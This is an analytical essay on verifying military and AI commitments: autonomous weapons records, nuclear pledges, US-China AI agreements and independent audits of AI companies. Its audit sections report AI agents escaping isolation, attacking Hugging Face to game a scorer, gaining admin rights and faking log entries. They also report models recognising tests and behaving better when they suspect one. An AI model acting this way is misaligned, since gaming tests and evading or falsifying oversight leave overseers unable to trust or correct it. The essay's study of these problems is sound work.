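Anthropic declined to comment on the Pentagon's statement and could not have checked it from its own systems, because it cannot see the models once it has delivered them. Palantir presumably knows which models Maven calls, but it has a strong commercial reason not to contradict the Pentagon. There were also reasons to doubt that everyone would comply promptly. In March some military users told Military Times that colleagues were stalling or preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended, and one contractor's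 chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

SpaceWar reported in March that contractors would have to certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. An official could check a contractor's accounts and software for current use, but it is less clear whether the certificate covers earlier use. If an engineer used Claude Code to write part of Maven in 2025, that code may still be running after Palantir has disconnected the model, and it may contain no record of who or what wrote it.

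Michael's later remarks were narrower than the October statement. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November that asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, adding that the Pentagon did not use Claude for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refused to do. He may have been speaking loosely or leaving room for some other use, such as cyber defence.

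## Pledges on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Lethal autonomous warfare, one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, has been on the United Nations agenda for more than ten years. Many critics want a rule that a person must decide on every attack. The United States and China have made a similar promise about nuclear weapons and, more recently, about military decisions in general. An outsider checking any of these promises has to find out who or what made a decision, and the armed forces keep most of the evidence to themselves.

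### The same drone, with and without an operator

A remotely controlled drone sends video to an operator, who picks a target and gives the command to fire. An autonomous version can have the same body, camera and missile. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that the only difference may be whether the software waits for the command.

An inspector could ask to read the software, though armies would find that far too intrusive. Even if the host agreed and she confirmed by hash that all 200 drones at a base carried the approved program, a technician could load a different one that evening and restore the original the day before her next visit. Her hashes would match both times. The change could be tiny, because a drone that already finds targets and submits them for human approval would only need the approval step removed. Altmann considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm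 in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own.

Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones by looking for guns, bomb bays and underwing missile mounts. But about 40 countries had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up.

### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013 Altmann, a German physicist, and Mark Gubrud proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their treaty would require an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international organisation would check compliance in five steps.

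1. During an attack, a recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, a video of her hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and her commander. Another recorder on the weapon stores what it fired and when.
2. Software computes a hash of each record, from which nobody can reconstruct the record itself.
3. The hashes and their times go into separate memory units that inspectors can read. Immediately after the attack, the control station also sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.
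4. The organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure connection. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks at random and adds any that look suspicious. The state hands over those records, and the organisation hashes them again. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the records in the meantime.

A weapon that destroys itself when it strikes would first send its data to the control station, which would store both hashes.

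The state has to hand over the hashes before it knows which attacks the organisation will choose to check, so it cannot wait and falsify only those records. Suppose an army makes 100,000 drone attacks in a year, and the records of 1,000 of them show that no operator gave the command. As with 1,000 missing chips, a random check of 300 attacks would very probably find at least one of these.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces routinely record remote attacks already.

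### Staged records and jammed links

A hash protects a record from later changes, but it does not show that the original record was true. An army could have an operator press the button at the right moments while the weapon selected its own targets. The camera would film the operator's hands, and the hashes would match. If all 1,000 forbidden attacks had staged records, the organisation could read all 100,000 records and find no violations.

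The state also owns the clocks and the recorders. If inspectors collect hashes twice a year, the state has up to six months to replace a record and its hash together, unless the memory units resist tampering. Sending the hashes out within minutes would mostly solve this, but it would show the inspecting organisation, and anyone who hacked its computers, how many attacks the state was making and when. The times alone could reveal the pace of an offensive, so Altmann seems too optimistic in thinking that a stolen database would give an enemy no useful intelligence. The state might hide the pace by mixing in dummy entries.

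An army could also leave an attack out of its records. Altmann suggests collecting witness reports and searching the internet, and the victims have good reason to help. If they can document a strike for which the attacker has no hash, they can show that the attacker's records are incomplete. This requires knowing who fired, which was hard to establish at Ghouta.

Some breaches might show in the pattern of an attack, though a lone drone that selects a single truck would not stand out. Altmann mentions reactions too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. If each of 20 operators needs at least ten seconds to judge a target, together they can approve at most 120 targets a minute, so an attack on 600 separate targets in one minute would be hard to reconcile with human approval of each one.

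Jamming is a harder problem, because autonomy is most useful when the enemy has cut the link to the operator. If an operator chooses a tank and the drone loses contact for the last kilometre, her records end before the strike. They would look the same if the drone had then chosen a different target itself. An inspecting organisation would miss many breaches if it accepted jamming as an excuse for incomplete records, but rejecting the excuse would mean accusing armies that had complied. A treaty could require weapons to abort when they lose contact, though an army facing heavy jamming would be very reluctant to agree.

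Waiting some months to open the records protects plans and positions, but the video also shows how well the cameras work and how operators choose targets, which may still be secret years later. In a long war, a state could keep insisting that its records were too sensitive to release. Altmann acknowledges that nobody knows whether states would hand them over, and that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat.

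Even an honest record may show very little human judgement. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes the risk that operators will approve a computer's recommendations automatically. The records would at least show how long each operator took, and if the typical time were three seconds, outsiders could reasonably doubt that operators were using much judgement.

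The scheme is therefore better at helping an honest state prove its innocence than at catching a determined cheat. Altmann suggests states could start using it before a treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary that holds the hashes and confirms that a recording is authentic. That looks like its most realistic use, since a state falsely accused of an autonomous attack would have good reason to take part.

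### Why five years would help so little

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make rules on data centre computing verifiable. They attribute the difference to technical limits specific to weapons and to political sensitivity, and say that mobile devices used for sensitive purposes are the hardest to regulate.

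AI commitments are harder to verify on mobile weapons than in data centres, which stay in one place. A drone has to be light and work without a connection, and an enemy may capture it along with any verification hardware it carries. Armies also want to hide how their weapons recognise targets, because an enemy who knew could learn to fool the weapons.

These ratings cover detailed rules about how weapons behave. Altmann is more hopeful and believes checks after the fact could establish compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty". Much of the disagreement arises because Altmann treats political will as a separate problem, and the main one, while Harack and colleagues include it in the rating. Their approach is more useful to a government deciding whether to rely on a treaty, because a method can't produce evidence if no army will permit it.

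### Rules about what outsiders can see

Negotiators could instead limit features of the weapons that are visible from outside.

| Limit | What an outsider can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Drones at declared bases | Small drones in hidden stores, and whether the counted ones choose their own targets |
| Range | Size, fuel or battery capacity, test flights | Autonomous attacks close to the front |
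| Payload | Size, weight and weapon fittings | Small drones that kill one person at a time |
| A required communications link | Antennas and radio signals | Whether anyone uses the link to make decisions |
| Swarm size | How many drones fly together | Several small swarms, or a single autonomous drone |
| Public tests | How the weapon behaves that day | A different program loaded afterwards |

States exchanged photographs of their major weapons, and the weight and gun calibre of their tanks, under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. They still do so under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Altmann would add the size of uncrewed weapons, along with base inspections and observers at military exercises.

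Requiring a communications link comes closest to addressing the concern about human control. If an armed drone cannot receive commands after launch, no operator can be controlling it. But many cruise missiles also lack a link and fly to coordinates that a person chose beforehand. A treaty would probably have to exempt them, and the exemption might also cover a missile whose software can switch to another target.

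A payload limit could easily miss the weapons that worry people most. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a drone needs only a small explosive charge to kill someone.

Limits on range and numbers also reduce the damage from breaches that nobody detects. If no drones can fly more than 50 kilometres, cities and missile bases far behind the front are out of their reach, even if a state secretly lets every drone choose its own targets.

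### Two more years in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be legally binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups then asked the convention's November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

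According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

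The convention works by consensus, so any member could block inspections even if the other 127 wanted them. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers think states should prepare for a process outside the UN framework. A treaty negotiated that way could have stricter checks, but the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably not join.

Altmann observed in 2024 that verification had not yet been prominent in this debate. Verification will matter more if the instrument becomes binding, particularly in the United States, where two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. Doubts about verification were a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

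### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders might never detect a breach of this pledge, because a missile launched by a computer looks just like one launched by a president, and a computer given the authority to launch might never use it. The statement is often grouped with pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, such as the one China has made since 1964. Inspectors can't verify China's pledge in advance, but a breach would be highly visible.

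Other states can also look for practices that fit a no-first-use policy, such as storing warheads apart from missiles. This evidence is ambiguous, because a country also needs usable weapons to retaliate, but other states have even less to look for when checking the 2024 pledge.

The promise not to aim nuclear missiles at anyone is a closer comparison. In January 2022 the five main nuclear powers repeated that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at each other or at any other state, according to the text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. A missile's target is computer data that a crew can change within minutes, so this promise has the same weakness as a rule about a drone's software. Within eight weeks, Russia had invaded Ukraine and President Putin had put his nuclear forces on special alert.

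Outsiders have missed automation in nuclear command before. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the leadership, it could pass on authority to launch. Most accounts say a small crew in a bunker still had to act. The Western public first learned of it in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

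States could agree on some nuclear weapons rules that outsiders can observe too. They could ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines, which outsiders can often recognise by their design. But a crewed submarine could still receive its orders from a computer. Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems would give people more time to think, though this does not work for missiles on submarines at sea. Governments could also describe their launch procedures to each other or invite observers to exercises. However, the descriptions would only be declarations, and the exercises might not follow the procedures for a real war.

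The 2024 pledge also does not cover the advice that reaches the decision maker. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He had no power to launch anything, but his judgement shaped what his superiors heard. If an AI system had wrongly confirmed the attack and his superiors had ordered a launch, humans would still have made the decision. The American government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does cover such advice, because it promises human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but China has no way to check that promise either.

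### What the Shenzhen summit added

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

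This agreement covers much more than the 2024 statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Xi's reported words were more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

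Bessent's two phrases also describe different rules. A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision would cover every drone strike. Under a rule limited to major actions, an army could let thousands of drones choose their own targets and say that no single strike was major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two sides have yet to define "major" or explain how anyone would monitor compliance.

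The same day, Putin joined Trump and Xi in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The declaration promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The two governments have also started a regular dialogue on AI, with the first round held during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a preview of the Shenzhen meeting, an investor asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo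 says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

Reports sent through an incident channel are declarations. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the United States could say it was an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack. The channel could still become a source of evidence over time. If China independently detected ten such intrusions in a year and the United States had already reported nine of them, China would have some reason to believe the next report. It would have less reason if the United States had reported only two.

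### Is a promise nobody can check worth having?

The first argument for such a promise is that it can change how the government that makes it behaves. Armies run on written orders, and a public commitment can influence what weapons they buy, how they train operators and what their lawyers approve. It also gives an officer a reason to object if she is ordered to switch on an autonomous mode. If she tells a journalist, the government has to explain why it broke its promise.

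The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, offers some evidence that a ban can hold without inspection. The protocol has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have made such lasers a regular weapon. This evidence is weak because armies may not have wanted the lasers much, while many want autonomous drones a great deal.

The case against unverified pledges is that they can burden only those who keep them. An army that gives up autonomous drones may lose a battle to one that promised to do so but kept them. Altmann argues that in arms control generally, even honest states have a reason to keep weapons secretly if they fear that others are cheating. A false promise can also lead others to neglect their defences.

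A simple condition helps to decide between these arguments. A government that cares only about the consequences will keep an unverified promise if

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

A 5 per cent chance of exposure deters a government from cheating only if the harm from exposure would be more than 20 times the gain. In a war with heavy jamming, autonomy could determine whether a drone hits its target, so a bare promise to forgo it is unlikely to hold. Such a promise may hold better if each side expects the other to retaliate in kind, as the Geneva Protocol did between armies that both had gas.

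A country usually gains much less from letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, and may end up worse off, because an error could lead to its own destruction. Neither side has to give up a weapon or lower its guard because the other has made the promise. The 2024 pledge is therefore worth having even though nobody can check it. It is least reliable when a government fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders, which was the fear behind Perimeter.

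The Shenzhen agreement would be more useful in writing, and a joint text that defined "major military actions" would not require inspectors. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer cannot cite an agreement that exists only in a television interview, and a government can hardly face consequences for breaking terms that nobody has published.

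## What an independent audit of an AI company can establish

AI companies have put many of their promises in writing, so an auditor at least has a text to check their conduct against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a thorough audit of a leading AI developer would involve, including access to non-public information. How much the auditors could establish depends on the kind of promise the company has made.

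### Records, budgets and triggers

Promises about procedure are the easiest to audit, because following a procedure normally leaves records. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor compares the dates on the test results with those in the release log. She also compares a hash of the model the company tested with a hash of the one it released, since engineers may keep adjusting a model until a few days before release. If the company promised to report serious incidents within a fixed time, she reads internal messages to find out when staff first knew of an incident, which may be well before the date on the official report.

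Test records can prove that a test took place, but not that it was adequate. A company could keep a promise to test its model by asking it 20 easy questions. The auditor can object only if the promise or an outside standard specifies what an adequate test is.

To check promises about resources, an auditor needs accounts and usage logs. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

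An auditor could have settled much of this within days. Large clusters run scheduling software that records who used which chips and for how long, so she could have added up the team's hours. The bigger problem would have been that the pledge didn't specify when the team would get its chips. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, each usable for four years. The pledged fifth would be 80,000 chip-years. The company could have supplied that as 20,000 chips from the first day, or as nothing for three years and 80,000 chips in the fourth. If the pledge allowed the second schedule, the team's complaint after ten months did not prove a breach.

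The auditor would also have had to decide which work counted as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company short of its target could reach it by relabelling jobs. A random sample of the jobs would expose crude relabelling, but people would still honestly disagree about how to classify some of them.

If a company promises to pause when a model turns out to be dangerous, an auditor can't check whether it keeps the promise until the danger appears. Before then, the company's records may look the same whether or not it means to keep it. The auditor can still check whether the company runs the tests that would reveal the danger, who would decide to stop, and whether engineers have ever practised stopping a large training run. If the company alone judges whether the danger has appeared, it can avoid the pause by deciding that it hasn't.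 Tying the pause to a numerical limit on a named test would leave less room for that.

### What public documents reveal

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how much an outsider can verify without special access. They studied the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on every one, for 480 scores in total. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator required.

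The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did much worse on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models. Because the study measured disclosure, a company could have raised its score just by publishing more. The result still reflects poorly on the commitments themselves, since outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had publicly agreed to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met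 them, and that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing.

### What more access adds

An auditor may have three kinds of access to a company. With access only to the model's outputs, she sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does, though the company may switch off its filters for her. With access to the model's weights and internals, she can train it further or examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Access to staff and documents helps her find out whether the model she is testing is the one customers use, and what else the company is running.

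Brundage and colleagues explain why this last kind matters. An audit's findings can be accurate for the model examined but wrong for the company as a whole, because the company may also have a riskier internal model that nobody showed the auditor. Engineers may give the audited model a new tool the week after the audit. The company may also protect its stored weights poorly even if its public service is well defended.

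They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals, compute records, incident files and interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
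| AAL-3, high | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat |

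At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A clean AAL-2 report is therefore good evidence against carelessness but weak evidence against fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

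A January 2026 estimate was that AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. This looks optimistic, because AAL-4 needs many of the hardware checks and secure logs that Harack and colleagues expected to take about five years from July 2025.

Most outside assessments so far have been closer to the lower levels. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored them. Each company also approved which of its secrets METR could publish. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on documents, so it would not have uncovered a fact that all of them left out. According to METR, the documents included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.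 These were enough to find weaknesses in the argument, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### Six days with the Hugging Face logs

Auditors can learn much more from raw logs. In July and August 2026 OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days on site. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

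OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other while they took a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored it. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The best evidence of motive was in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had recorded. Defense One (2026) reported that the investigation showed the attack was much more sophisticated than people had realised.

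The investigators also checked whether their records were complete. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and added 1,196 transcripts. Some of these were duplicates. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They judged that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's traffic, although many transcripts had small gaps.

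In this case the agents themselves had tried to edit the logs, whereas auditors usually worry that the company has done so. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries that disguised what command an agent had run. The fakes METR found were small and obvious. However, by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way but could not rule this out.

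METR's investigators could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it gives an outsider little basis for judging whether OpenAI had kept its security promises.

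### Certifying a model

Promises about a model are harder to audit than promises about a company's procedures. A tester who gets a model to produce working attack code has proved that it can, but if she fails, the model may lack the ability, or she may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools. Access to the weights reduces this doubt because she can train the model briefly on similar tasks. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

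Tests of good behaviour have a statistical limit as well. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below about

3 ÷ n.

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. That still allows for up to a million failures in a billion conversations.

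The formula assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this.

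There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But after the training, the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not suspect a test.

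By February 2026 the problem had made one outside assessment inconclusive. According to Anthropic's published account of its tests on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests but many signs that the model recognised them as tests. Apollo gave no formal verdict because it did not expect to learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments. The agents in the Hugging Face case went further. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and worked on making a forbidden solution look like a permitted one, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

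If a model recognises 90 per cent of its 3,000 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour then rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In practice the auditor doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so she can't calculate the limit.

An auditor can reasonably report that in three weeks of tests on one version of a model, with certain filters on, her team found no sign of a particular ability. No test can support a certificate stating that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, for example because the company has changed the model. Auditors can also rely less on staged tests, which a model may recognise, and more on records of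 its real work.

### Hiring software in New York

Companies may not get an audit even when the law requires one. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law on employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

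The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. When an employer's website has no audit report, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

Officials could have looked further but mostly didn't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

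Better audits would not have solved this, because the city had no list of the employers that were required to have one. An AI company could create the same gap by deciding which of its models are important enough to audit. Auditors would need a list of all its large models, including those it uses only internally, and a way to check whether the list is complete. The compute records in AAL-2 and above are useful partly for this reason.

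### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York employers also choose and pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again the next year. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, with 473 plants that had to commission pollution audits (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

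AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, and payment arrangements vary. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. It used about $400,000 worth of credits in the Hugging Face investigation. METR also depends on companies to invite it, and it disclosed that while drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report, it was conscious that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some judgement calls but stood by its conclusions.

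Accenture, a consulting firm, is in a weaker position. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, because Accenture could lose much more than an audit fee if it displeased Anthropic. But banning such ties would not solve the problem of how to fund evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the field needs a viable business model.

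Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- a programme to accredit auditors, which could provide a public register of qualified ones
- a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation
- standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors
- at AAL-3 and above, payment from someone other than the company

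The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning auditors at random from the register and re-checking some of their work. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed.

Rotation is a common remedy in financial auditing. Under American law, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years, and the European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten. Rotation would be harder in AI, because few organisations can do the work and new evaluators need time to learn a company's systems. METR misunderstood the name of one of the most important agents until its third visit to OpenAI. If the same few evaluators rotate among rival companies, each company will also worry about leaks. For now, changing the people in charge every few years may be more practical than changing the organisation.

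### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for doing so. Outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally, as in the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the model does not reveal.

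On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture are also evaluators. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal.

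| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff on an approved list | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
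| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), are the stronger on paper. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks cannot refuse examiners, while Anthropic invited its evaluators.

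*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and if Transluce made a similar discovery about another internal-only model, it could not publish the finding.

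Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how rules about talking to staff can limit an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under those terms, Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that employees outside the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

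Suppose five of a company's 500 researchers know about a hidden problem. An evaluator who interviews 20 researchers at random has about an 18 per cent chance of speaking to at least one of them. If the company chooses the 20, the chance may be zero. Access to internal messages would help, because the evaluator could search for the problem without knowing whom to ask. However, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told the broadcaster that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack.

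METR's work at OpenAI will start with the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it is more a contractor than an auditor.

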